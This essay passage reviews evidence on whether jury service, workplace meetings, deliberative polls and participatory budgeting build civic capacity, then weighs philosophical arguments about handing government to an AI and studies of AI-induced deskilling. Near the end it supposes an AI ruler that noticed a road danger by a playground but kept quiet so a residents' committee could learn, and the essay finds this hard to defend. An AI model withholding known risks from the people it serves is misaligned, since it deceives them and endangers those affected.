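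This second result is poor evidence that thorough argument raises turnout. If it did, unanimity should have raised turnout among the jurors who actually deliberated. The coefficients Hans and colleagues report imply that unanimity made a difference of 22 points among jurors who never got to deliberate and less than one point among those who did. They had allowed that merely expecting to deliberate might have an effect, but it is hard to believe that expecting an argument does so much more than having one. A more mundane explanation is geography, since every juror they counted as serving under a unanimity rule was in Colorado or North Carolina. Anything else that raised turnout in those two states would look like an effect of unanimity.

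Public service may make people vote more for a while even if they don't deliberate or decide anything. Spain drafts polling officers by lottery, and those who don't turn up risk prosecution. The officers check identity papers, watch their neighbours vote all day and count the ballots. *Compulsory civic duty and turnout* (Artes and Jurado, 2023) compared 279 people who served in the general election of April 2019 with 1,319 who were not drafted. The officers were about 8 per cent more likely to report voting in the local and European elections a month later. By November the difference had vanished, and their attitudes to voting and democracy had not changed even in the first month. A day of clerical work raised turnout only briefly, which is less than Mill had in mind. If the jurors' gain is real, it is impressive because it lasted several years.

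### Twenty minutes a week in a factory

Pateman claimed that having a say at work makes people more active in politics, but for fifty years no one tested this with a proper experiment. *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) describes one with 1,752 workers, nearly all women, in a Chinese textile factory. Each sewing group normally began the day with a 20-minute lecture from its supervisor. Wu and Paluck randomly chose some of the 65 groups and changed one of these meetings a week for six weeks. In the changed meetings, the supervisor kept quiet, the workers discussed problems with the work, and each worker announced her own production goal. In the other groups, a researcher watched the usual lecture.

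Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers filled in a survey. One item asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn. On a six-point scale of such attitudes, where 4 means slight agreement, workers from the talking groups averaged 3.87 and the others 4.23. Those from the talking groups were also less inclined to think that people get what they deserve, and they reported following political news more and having more of a say in family decisions. A smaller experiment with 172 administrative staff at an American university also found less deference to authority two weeks after the meetings ended, but the result was only just statistically significant.

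This is a surprising amount of change from two hours of talk, and some of it could be politeness. The researchers who ran the friendly meetings also handed out the surveys, so workers may have guessed which answers the researchers would like. The workers also reported their own political activity. The factory's output is harder to fake. According to a summary of a talk Wu gave at the University of Virginia, productivity in the talking groups rose by 10.6 per cent and stayed up for nine weeks, and how often people spoke mattered more than the information they exchanged or the goals they set.

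The workers had surprisingly little power. They made no joint decisions, and nobody had to act on what they said. Pateman would not have called this full participation, and might have called it pseudo-participation. But they did control their own weekly targets, and they had a boss who listened. Whether the result counts as civic education depends on what one wants from citizens. A woman who no longer assumes that the world is fair is closer to Mill's Englishman, who calls a thing a shame, than to his patient Frenchman. That change would help people notice that their government was failing, but it wouldn't help them run a better one.

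Finland took a more formal approach, giving workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or an advisory council from 1991. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared firms covered by the law with firms that were not, before and after it took effect. Labour productivity rose, and firms dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed. But workers were no less likely to quit, as one would expect them to be if having a voice made them feel the place was partly theirs. In an earlier version of the paper, Harju and colleagues also report that a 2008 reform, which extended representation to the shop floor, had similarly limited effects. Their interviews suggest that the representatives passed information back and forth but gained labour little power.

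None of these outcomes is civic, so the Finnish results can't show whether the representatives became better citizens. But they are relevant to premise 4 of the educative argument, which weighs people's education against worse decisions, because there was no loss of productivity in Finland, just as there was none in the Chinese factory.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event was called America in One Room. Participants talked in moderated groups of about thirteen, with balanced briefing papers, and questioned experts. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed them for over a year, along with 844 people who answered the same surveys but did not attend.

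By the end of the weekend, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Ten months later they had largely drifted back and no longer differed clearly from the people who had stayed at home, which suggests that one good discussion doesn't permanently change people's opinions.

Other changes did last. After ten months the participants were more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which party controlled the House and which the Senate. They hadn't known this any better on the day they flew home, so they must have learned it afterwards. A year on, they were following the presidential campaign more closely. Fishkin and colleagues report that more of them also voted, and call this a civic awakening.

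The participants had agreed to spend a weekend arguing about politics with strangers, so they may have been more ready to become interested in politics than the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues checked for differences and found that the two groups started out alike on party, the usual demographics, their opinion of people who disagreed with them, and most questions about political knowledge. But these checks can't rule out a difference in how ready people were to become interested.

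The strangest result is how participants intended to vote a year after Dallas. They favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8, a difference equivalent to 12 in every 100 participants switching sides. By then the weekend's effect on their policy views had mostly worn off, and greater engagement doesn't obviously favour one candidate. Fishkin and colleagues argue that engagement made people in the political middle connect their views to their vote, and say that the parties' positions could be reversed in a different election. The two groups may also have differed in some way that the checks missed.

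### Three and a half years in Sierra Leone

The Dallas participants decided nothing, but some bodies do have power. British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly of 2004, a random sample of residents, wrote a proposal that went to a public vote. Gastil and colleagues thought it was the body most likely to match the effects of jury service. In participatory budgeting, residents choose how to spend part of a public budget. A similar programme in rural Sierra Leone lasted far longer than a jury trial or a weekend meeting.

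The programme was called GoBifo, "Move Forward" in Krio. Each village got about $4,667, or roughly $100 per household, to spend on projects villagers planned through a committee, subject to approval from above. One of the three people who signed for the money had to be a woman, and staff pressed women and adults under 35 to attend, speak and run their own projects. A facilitator spent about a day a week in each village, for a total of about six months of help. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, randomly assigned 118 villages to the programme and 118 to a comparison group. They wrote down what they would measure before they looked at the results, so they couldn't select the favourable ones afterwards.

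GoBifo delivered most of its money, and it brought villages better schools and latrines and more trade. The researchers then tested whether the villagers had learned to govern themselves. They offered every village building materials if it raised some money of its own, gave each a decision to make together, and watched how it shared out something valuable. After three and a half years of practice, the GoBifo villages raised no more money than the others and made decisions no differently. Women who had helped manage projects were no more likely to attend or speak at meetings afterwards.

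This is the most damaging result for premise 2, the claim that deciding public matters with real effect makes people more capable. The programme involved real money, plenty of discussion and years of practice. Casey and colleagues suggest that the villagers may have had less authority than the rules implied, since chiefs kept as much control over the new committees as over similar bodies elsewhere. They contrast this with India, where reserved seats on village councils give women real power over sizeable budgets. They may be right, but a believer in participation can't dismiss every failure on the grounds that the participation wasn't real enough.

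A better defence is that the comparison villages also had collective decisions to make. More than half of them already had a development committee when the study began, and everyone in rural Sierra Leone has to get roads mended without much help from the state. The experiment shows that a lot more organised participation taught people nothing that the researchers could detect, but it doesn't show what would happen to villagers who had nothing to decide.

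### Obeying a rule you voted for

People may also behave differently under a rule because they chose it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had people play a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. The players voted on whether to adopt a penalty for cheating. A computer then either applied the result of the vote or made the choice at random, and the players learned which had happened. The penalty increased cooperation more when the players had voted it in than when the computer had imposed it.

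The random override matters because groups that vote for a penalty contain more of the people who like penalties. Suppose people who vote yes would cooperate 80 per cent of the time under the penalty, whether it was chosen or imposed, and people who vote no would cooperate 40 per cent of the time. If a group is evenly split, it would cooperate 60 per cent of the time under an imposed penalty. A group that adopts the penalty by three votes to one would cooperate 70 per cent of the time, because it has more yes voters, even if voting changed nobody's behaviour. Because the computer overrode some votes, the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way when the penalty was chosen in some groups and imposed in others.

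A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, reweights the voters to match their share of all players. It confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in a second experiment, where people did a real task and their pay didn't depend on how hard anyone else worked. Perhaps a vote mostly reassures people that others will cooperate too, which wouldn't matter in the second experiment.

The effect in both experiments could appear without anyone becoming more capable, so neither experiment is about education. The effect is a separate reason for letting people decide, because the same good rule may work less well when somebody else imposes it than when people choose it themselves. That would also apply to a good despot's rules.

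### Which capacities grew

Sorting the results by what the researchers measured makes the gaps easier to see.

| Capacity | Where it grew | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Dallas participants, ten months later | The same people, on the same questions, straight after the weekend |
| Efficacy | Dallas participants, ten months later | Women in Sierra Leone, in their attitudes to their own ability to lead |
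| Later participation | Infrequent voters on criminal juries, over several years; Spanish election officers, after one month; Chinese workers, by their own account, after one month | Civil jurors and frequent voters; Spanish election officers, after seven months; women at village meetings in Sierra Leone |
| Public spirit | At most, players who had voted for their own rule, during the game | Villages in Sierra Leone asked to raise money for a shared project |

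The effect on later participation has the most evidence, largely because governments keep records of who votes. The evidence for a gain in knowledge comes from two questions about Congress. Hans and colleagues mention a 1992 doctoral study by Paula Consolini in which jurors learned a good deal about the courts and some became more confident about politics, but almost anyone who sits through a trial would learn something about courts.

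The evidence is weakest for public spirit. The most realistic test of it was in Sierra Leone, where villages had their own money at stake, and practice made no difference. None of these studies tested judgment or responsibility, the parts of civic capacity that the educative argument relies on most. Dallas participants changed their minds, but that doesn't show that they did so for good reasons or would reason better about the next question. Researchers could test judgment directly by giving a new case with a hidden flaw in the evidence to jurors who had completed a trial and jurors whose trials had collapsed, and seeing who spots the flaw.

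### Authority, discussion or selection

The gains were not largest where people had the most power, which counts against the real-stakes condition. The factory workers and the Dallas participants changed despite having almost no power, while the villagers, who had money to spend, did not. Criminal juries have more final authority than civil ones and did better, as the condition predicts, but criminal cases are also more gripping. In the Seattle sample, jurors on criminal trials rated the experience more highly, and the jurors who enjoyed it most voted more afterwards.

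Discussion explains the gains somewhat better. People talked in every setting where gains lasted more than a month. But they also talked in Sierra Leone and on civil juries, which showed no such gains, so discussion isn't sufficient.

None of these studies held the discussion constant and varied only the power, so none can properly separate their effects. Researchers could do this by convening several citizens' panels on the same local question, giving them all the same briefing and moderators, and promising a random half that the council will do whatever they decide. If the panels with power learned no more than the others, that would be strong evidence against the real-stakes condition. Until someone tries this, real stakes seem probably unnecessary for people to gain confidence and interest in politics. Whether they are needed to teach responsibility, where the condition always seemed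 most plausible, is untested.

Self-selection can't explain the results from China, Spain or Sierra Leone, where chance decided who took part. It is a concern for the Dallas results, and a bigger one for surveys that only compare people who have served on a jury with people who haven't, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Jury Service Boosts Public Trust in Courts, But Fewer Americans Are Serving* (2026). Americans who had served in the past five years were about 9 points more likely to regard the courts as legitimate, after adjustment for age, education, party and other factors. But people who already respect the courts may be less likely to try to avoid jury service. In the same research, greater civic knowledge was associated with a difference of about 14 points, which casts some doubt on premise 3, the claim that nothing else teaches citizens as well. A civics class might do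 more for trust in the courts than jury service does, although that figure is also only a correlation.

### How few people take part

In 2025 only 4 per cent of American adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had served on a jury in the past five years, down from an average of 9 per cent before 2020. At that rate, even if nobody served twice, only 48 per cent of Americans would sit on a jury over sixty years of adult life. The main reason is that fewer cases go to trial, as parties settle and defendants plead guilty. In the federal courts, the share of civil cases that went to trial fell from 5.5 per cent in 1962 to 0.8 per cent in 2013.

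Most people who serve on juries won't change how often they vote. The gain was among infrequent voters who served on criminal trials, about a quarter of the jurors Gastil and colleagues analysed. If 10 million of America's 250 million adults have served recently, about 2.5 million of them belong to that group. Raising their turnout by 4.3 percentage points would add roughly 108,000 votes to a national election. That is too small a gain to justify keeping juries by itself, and far less than Tocqueville had in mind when he called the jury a free public school that is always open.

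Assemblies reach even fewer people. Giving 100 million voters one turn each would take about 191,000 weekends like the one in Dallas, so Fishkin and colleagues are piloting technology to run such discussions on a much larger scale. Spain drafts about 180,000 polling officers by lottery for each election, or 0.7 per cent of voters under 65, and what they gain fades completely within seven months.

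Workplaces are the exception. Most adults spend decades in one, and the meetings in the Chinese factory replaced lectures by supervisors. If the change in those workers lasted, such meetings would make people less deferential without taking extra work time. But Wu and Paluck surveyed the workers only four weeks after the meetings stopped, and learning to speak up about making clothes doesn't teach workers how a public budget works.

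## 2016 to 2025: whether the argument holds against an AI that decides better

Even the best results from juries and workplaces are modest, and none shows that taking part improves people's judgment. An AI that governed much better than people do could offer shorter hospital queues, safer roads and fewer wrongful convictions in exchange. Philosophers could draw on an older version of this problem, because some people have always been better at governing than others.

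### Estlund's case against rule by the wise

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes was a forerunner of Brennan's moderate epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) grants that some citizens know better than others what a government should do, that they would use that knowledge in good faith, and that education helps people to govern wisely. But he rejects Mill's scheme because he thinks rulers need a justification that nobody under them could reasonably reject.

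Suppose university graduates get two votes each. They may be richer than other people, or share some prejudice that does more harm than their education does good. A government could correct for the known differences by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matched the population in race, class and sex. But the sample might still share a fault that nobody has thought to test for. A citizen could reasonably suspect this, and Estlund thinks that is enough to rule out the scheme, even if the suspicion is wrong.

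Estlund also recalls that Plato wanted the wisest few to rule, and that Aristotle answered that even the wisest person decides better together with others, much as several good students working together on an exam will outscore the best of them. But Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would only make the decision worse, and he thought such a person ought to rule. This disagreement matters more for AI than for graduates, because no human has plausibly been that much wiser than everyone else, but an AI might be.

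Mill held that having a vote gives people a motive to improve. Estlund doubts that they need a vote for this, since people without votes would have good reason to argue well if the discussion influenced those who had them. Mill's despot would listen only to a few subjects with established reputations, whereas an AI could read a submission from every citizen. That would give people a reason to think about public affairs, at least for a while. But someone who writes to a ruler far wiser than herself will seldom tell it anything it hasn't already considered, except about conditions on her own street, and she may well stop writing after several polite replies.

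### Algorithms that nobody can follow

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapted Estlund's problem to computers. He defines algocracy as a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what the people in it can do. A country can drift into algocracy without any machine seizing power, and can have good reasons for every step.

He illustrates this with a warehouse. For centuries people stocked warehouses in ways that other people could follow, with books in one place and furniture in another. Amazon began using software that gives each item a barcode and assigns it to any shelf with room. This wastes less and fills orders faster, and everybody can see why the company does it. But no worker could keep track of where everything is, so workers follow the route the software gives them.

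Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions have to allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He thinks people must be able to examine the factors a system uses, not just know roughly what it is for, because otherwise the state isn't treating them as equals. This worry is about legitimacy, so it would stand even if participation taught nobody anything. But his claim about algorithms also matters to the educative argument, because people can't learn much from a decision whose reasons they can't follow.

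One response is to resist these systems by blocking them or taking them apart. Danaher doubts that anyone could do this across all of government, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also doubts that they should, because algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders it would otherwise miss. A carefully built system might also treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do, although it might copy their prejudices.

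The other response, accommodation, is to keep the systems and find a way for people to stay involved. Officials could review what the algorithm decides, as European law already required in some cases. But if only specialists can follow the reasoning, people would be ruled by experts instead of algorithms. Drugs or implants might one day make everyone as clever as the cleverest people alive, but even those people can't follow the most complex systems. Citizens could monitor the authorities with cameras and recorders, but they would get more data without being better able to understand it.

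Danaher finally suggests that each citizen could have an AI assistant. He compares this to chess, where teams of people and computers were then playing the best games in the world. Top human players could make poor partners because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. A citizen might likewise get the best results by doing whatever her assistant recommends, and Danaher fears that such citizens would receive good decisions without helping to make them. He thinks some combination of legal review and human enhancement offers the best chance, but he isn't optimistic.

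The assistant looks more promising now than it did in 2016, because a language model can answer as many questions about a budget as a resident wants to ask. She could learn a good deal about public finance this way. But she would be learning as Tocqueville's civil jurors learned from the judge, with even less say in the result than they had.

### Sætra's box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that has found a magical decision box. People feed it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it makes far better policy than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards.

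Sætra argues that people should use such a box, within limits. He holds that the first purpose of politics is to settle a society's basic values. The society should then adopt the policies that best serve those values, and in some areas AI may become better than people at finding them. He concludes that people should choose the values and let the AI choose the policies, which is the third degree of automated rule and stops short of a handover. He also insists on human supervision and a backup in case the system fails. The backup would be hard to maintain, because officials who never draw up a budget will eventually forget how.

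He answers the claim that people need politics to flourish by saying that few of them take much part in it now, and that some philosophers have rated wealth, leisure or study more highly. He even thinks participation might rise, because ordinary people would find it easier to join a debate about basic values than one about technical policy. But people often discover what they value by having to give something up for it. A resident may not know how much she cares about green space until she has to choose between a field and forty flats. If the AI makes all such choices, people will have much less to go on when they discuss their values.

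Sætra then takes up the educative argument, that participation might do people enough good to outweigh worse policies. He answers that citizens can have both the education and the better policies if they help to design the AI. His main example is a food charity in Pittsburgh.

### Twenty-three people and a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity, takes food that shops can't sell in time and finds organisations that can use it. On a busy day each of its dispatchers had to place over 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so a fifth of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which 23 donors, volunteers and staff from the charity and the receiving organisations helped design software to match donations with organisations.

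The participants looked at pairs of organisations that might receive a donation, which differed in factors such as distance and local poverty, and said which should get it. A program worked out from their answers how much weight each person gave to each factor, though people could also set the weights themselves. The result was a model of each participant's views. For every donation, each model's ranking of the possible recipients counts as a vote, and the software awards points by rank and adds them up.

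With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Suppose three models rank pantry A first, B second and C last, while two models rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although most of the models put A first, because no model ranked B last. The staff see the ranking with an explanation and make the decision.

When Lee and colleagues tested the software on past donations, it distributed the food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The participants learned more about algorithms and became more sympathetic to the charity. They also practiced judgment by working out what they thought was fair. The exercise exposed inconsistencies in the charity managers' own decisions.

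The participants had fairly real stakes while they were building the models. The staff kept the final say, but one share in 23 is far more than a voter gets. Once a model is finished, though, it votes and the person can stay at home. She has no reason to think about the next donation, nobody argues with her about it, and she may never find out what became of the food. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a similar complaint about AI agents that would stand in for voters, arguing that they undermine the participatory reasons for valuing democracy and may also stop politics from changing what people want. She could rebuild her model every year, but that would give her only a few hours of practice, and in a country of 50 million adults her model would count for as little as her vote does.

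Sætra's answer also depends on the kind of question the charity asked. How far to drive for the sake of a poorer neighbourhood is a matter of values, on which the software had no better answer than the participants, so consulting them didn't make the decisions worse. But his box is supposed to make better decisions than people on matters like tax policy. Deciding those matters themselves would give people practice but worse policy, which is the trade-off he hoped to avoid. If they left them to the box, they would get practice only in saying what they want. The evidence that people learn even this much comes from a small group of volunteers, 15 of whom finished all the individual sessions, and the people who ate the food took no part.

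### A ruler with its own values

Sætra leaves the choice of values to people, but Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an AI that makes that choice too. His "algocrat" reads everything ever digitised, considers citizens' preferences where it judges them relevant, and acts on its own judgment of justice and the common good. Many people already support a partial handover to AI. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40 per cent of Americans, 31 per cent of Britons and over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents.

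Lechterman uses the algocrat to test theories of why democracy is valuable. Instrumentalists value it for results such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. He argues that if the algocrat reliably produced better results, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand over power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes the complaint that experts might choose an AI's values badly from the complaint that they would be dominating everyone else however well they chose. Only the second complaint could apply to a ruler that chose well.

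According to Lechterman, even the second complaint may fail. Giving a king more power than his subjects ranks him above them, but the algocrat isn't a member of society and expects no privileges. Defenders of equality could reply that people can see they count equally when everyone has one vote, but, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, they may be unable to verify that a language model has treated everyone's input equally. Philosophers who value democracy for self-determination have a different reply, which Lechterman also reports. They argue that people under such a ruler would feel alienated because they couldn't see the world it made as their own work. He finds it unclear how much this alienation matters, and thinks many people might accept it in return for a large reduction in injustice.

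### A people's own record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any person or group. The usual objections, as Goldstein lists them in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, concern legitimacy, knowledge, abuse of power and demographics. The objections about knowledge and demographics clearly weaken, because anyone who assumes that the AI decides better has already set aside doubts about its knowledge, and an AI has no race or class of its own to favour.

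Estlund's version of the demographic objection is harder to dismiss. Some groups wrote far more than others of the material AI systems learn from, and the companies that build these systems have interests of their own. A citizen could reasonably suspect a hidden fault even if there wasn't one. Donahue thinks something would still be wrong with AI rule even if someone managed to dispel all such suspicions.

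He objects that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, not the individuals in it. Under AI rule a woman could still raise her children well or found a hospice. But suppose an AI ended child labour in her country. The children would be just as free as if the citizens had campaigned, argued and voted for the change, but the citizens would not have achieved it together.

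People can achieve something without being educated by it. They could end child labour, for example, without becoming any wiser or kinder. Donahue's objection concerns the achievement, so studies of voters and villagers can't refute it. Schools and simulations can't replace the achievement either, because ending child labour in a simulation doesn't help any real children. An achievement also remains after the skills behind it are lost. The campaigners will still have ended child labour even if their grandchildren don't know how to run a campaign.

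The objection has problems of its own. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, points out that even if a group can be an agent, we still need an explanation of why it would matter morally apart from its members. A nation with the chance to achieve something also has the chance to disgrace itself, and most nations have done both. The people who suffer from a worse decision also have little reason to accept it for the sake of other people's achievements. Someone who walks up a mountain that has a cable car has still climbed it, and taking the slower route harms nobody else. But if a citizens' committee insists on running famine relief itself when an AI could deliver the grain a month earlier, the survivors are unlikely to admire the committee for it.

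### A town budget

Lechterman's list of democracy's good results leaves out how taking part affects citizens. An instrumentalist who adds this effect can consistently refuse to hand government over to an AI, as long as citizens would lose more by no longer taking part than they would gain from better government. How long that is likely to remain true depends on the size of the loss and the gain.

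Suppose a town of 20,000 people, 16,000 of them adults, has a yearly budget of £40 million, and each year 500 residents spend several evenings deciding how to divide it. Suppose also that what each resident learns is worth £600, including the benefit to neighbours of having a more capable citizen among them for years afterwards. The total is £300,000 a year. An AI would do more good with the same £40 million, and the town has to decide whether to let it divide the money instead.

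| How much better the AI's budget is | Yearly gain from better decisions | Yearly value of what residents learn | Who should decide, on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £200,000 | £300,000 | Residents |
| 0.75% | £300,000 | £300,000 | Either |
| 2% | £800,000 | £300,000 | AI |
| 10% | £4 million | £300,000 | AI |

Doubling the value of what people learn would raise the break-even point only from 0.75 to 1.5 per cent. Even if all 16,000 adults took part and each gained £600 worth of education, the total would be £9.6 million, or 24 per cent of the budget. On these figures, the educational benefit can't go any higher, because the town has only so many residents and each can learn only so much in a year. If the AI's yearly gain exceeded that limit, it would outweigh the lost education. The gain from better decisions has a limit too, but probably a much higher one, since one well-placed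 flood barrier could save the town more than it spends in a year.

The town could also divide the work. Suppose the AI's budget is 4 per cent better, a gain of £1.6 million, of which £1.5 million comes from social care and roads. The AI decides those, while the residents keep parks and libraries, and what they learn from this is still worth £200,000. The town is then £1.7 million better off than it would be with no learning and no AI decisions, compared with £1.6 million if the AI decides everything and £300,000 if the residents do. But if the AI improves until it could get more than £200,000 of extra value out of parks and libraries, the town would do better, by the same calculation, to hand those over too.

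All this probably gives the residents' side too much credit, because a town with an extra £1.6 million could spend some of it on evening classes or a well-run mock council. So that side should count only what residents can't learn more cheaply another way.

### Putting civic capacity first

A defender of the educative argument could say that civic capacity takes priority over other goods, so that no amount of money or convenience makes up for losing it. Taken strictly, this view has terrible consequences, because residents would have to go on planning the town's ambulance cover even if the AI's plan would save ten lives a year, as long as they learned something from it. Strict priority might not even protect participation. People who die lose their civic capacity, and people who are very ill or badly schooled may have little chance to develop it, so someone who cared only about civic capacity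 might want an AI to run the hospitals and schools.

A milder version gives civic capacity priority only until everyone has enough of it to govern competently. This is much more reasonable, but existing democracies would find it hard to meet that standard, because most people in them get very little practice. At recent rates, about half of Americans will never serve on a jury. The milder version would also protect only the kinds of participation that make people more capable, and voting in large elections doesn't seem to be one of them.

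Estlund's 2019 paper suggests another limit. He compares epistocracy with paternalism, interfering in people's choices to save them from mistakes. A competent adult has a right to make her own mistakes, and she doesn't lose it because somebody else is wiser. Adults may overrule small children because the children fall below a minimum level of competence and the adults can prevent serious errors. If the same holds for communities, a town that runs its affairs adequately could keep control of them however brilliant the AI was.

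Estlund is discussing a right to equal power, and he leaves open how much weight it has. But a defender of the educative argument could borrow his minimum and let citizens decide for as long as they govern adequately. Citizens would then forgo all the good that the AI could have done beyond that point. They may also raise their standard of adequacy once they see what an AI can do. A century ago, mothers ordinarily died in about one in 200 births, and a hospital with that record would be considered inadequate now.

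### Counting citizens as part of the result

A defender could instead deny that the AI in the example decides better. If a good result includes capable citizens, an AI that improves the budget but leaves people passive may not have produced a better result. Danaher notes that the line between a procedure and its outcome is blurred. For instance, if officials get accurate evidence by treating a witness cruelly, the witness's suffering could count as part of the procedure or the outcome.

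This move is fair and has some practical value, since anyone who says that an AI governs better would have to measure what happens to the people it governs as well as the length of the waiting lists. But the town already counted the £300,000, and calling it part of the result doesn't make it any larger. A defender could give citizens' development more weight, but if she raises the weight every time the AI improves, she is giving that development priority over everything else, with the same consequences for the ambulances.

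### An AI that leaves decisions to people

If a good result includes capable citizens, an AI that aims at good results will aim to produce some. Given the town's figures, it would run social care and the roads and leave the parks and libraries to the residents. Sætra's box could do the same if people listed their own development among its goals. Mill described a human version of such a ruler, a despot who let towns manage their own affairs but kept the final say.

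This arrangement gives people most of what defenders of the educative argument want with the least sacrifice, but it reduces the argument to advice on how the AI should rule, no longer a reason to keep it out of power. The residents would keep their share of decisions only while the AI calculated that they should, and the share would shrink as the AI improved. They would also be given the decisions in which mistakes do the least harm, and so would get the least practice in responsibility. Donahue could also object that a people whose ruler handles all the hard cases will not achieve very much.

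To keep the residents serious, the AI would have to let some of their mistakes stand. Suppose they put a playground gate too close to a road, a car hits a child, and her parents discover that the AI had noticed the danger but kept quiet so that the committee could learn. It is hard to think of an explanation they should accept. The AI could warn the committee and still let it decide, which most people would prefer. But a committee that gets a reliable warning before every mistake will probably end up following the warnings, as the best chess partners did.

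A law could guarantee the residents' share, so that the AI couldn't take it back whatever it calculated. The people would then have final authority over part of their government, and the handover would no longer be complete. But each year that the AI improved, they would lose more by not letting it decide in their place, and they would have to keep choosing to accept that loss.

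## 2025 and 2026: what people lose when machines do the work

Residents who always follow an AI's advice may get worse at deciding without it. They could lose a skill they once had, or never acquire it because the AI was there from the start. Both are usually called deskilling. Residents could also keep the skill but stop noticing when the AI is wrong. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an older case in which pilots relied so heavily on autopilot that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended they use it as little as possible, to keep the skills they would need if it failed.

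Researchers have measured what happens to doctors, pupils and programmers when AI takes over part of their work. These studies did not look at people taking part in government, so applying their results to citizens requires care.

### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, the detection rate, is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226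 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A six-point fall in three months is startling among doctors this experienced, but it may not be a loss of skill. Nobody assigned them at random to work with or without AI, so something else that changed at the clinics that winter could be responsible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Osmani also suggests they may have changed their habits rather than lost an ability. The patients were different too, with more men and a slightly lower average age, but the fall remained after adjustment for both. The average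 number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI and 36.3 afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their first.

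The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. That would support the recovery argument, because citizens who were only out of the habit of governing could get back into it. But the Norwegian result isn't conclusive. Its margin of error would allow a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase and should have improved, so an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill.

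*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So the evidence that experts lose skills they already have is quite weak.

### Better practice, worse exams

The evidence that people fail to learn when AI does the work is much better, because researchers can give AI to only some learners, chosen at random. In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the book group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam, with about 27 marks out of 100 compared with 32. They didn't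 realise that they had learned less. The final version of the paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

Adults who already know their trade can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave a random half an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 4.15 points less out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17 per cent, though it is closer to 15. They think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

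Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group at work and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
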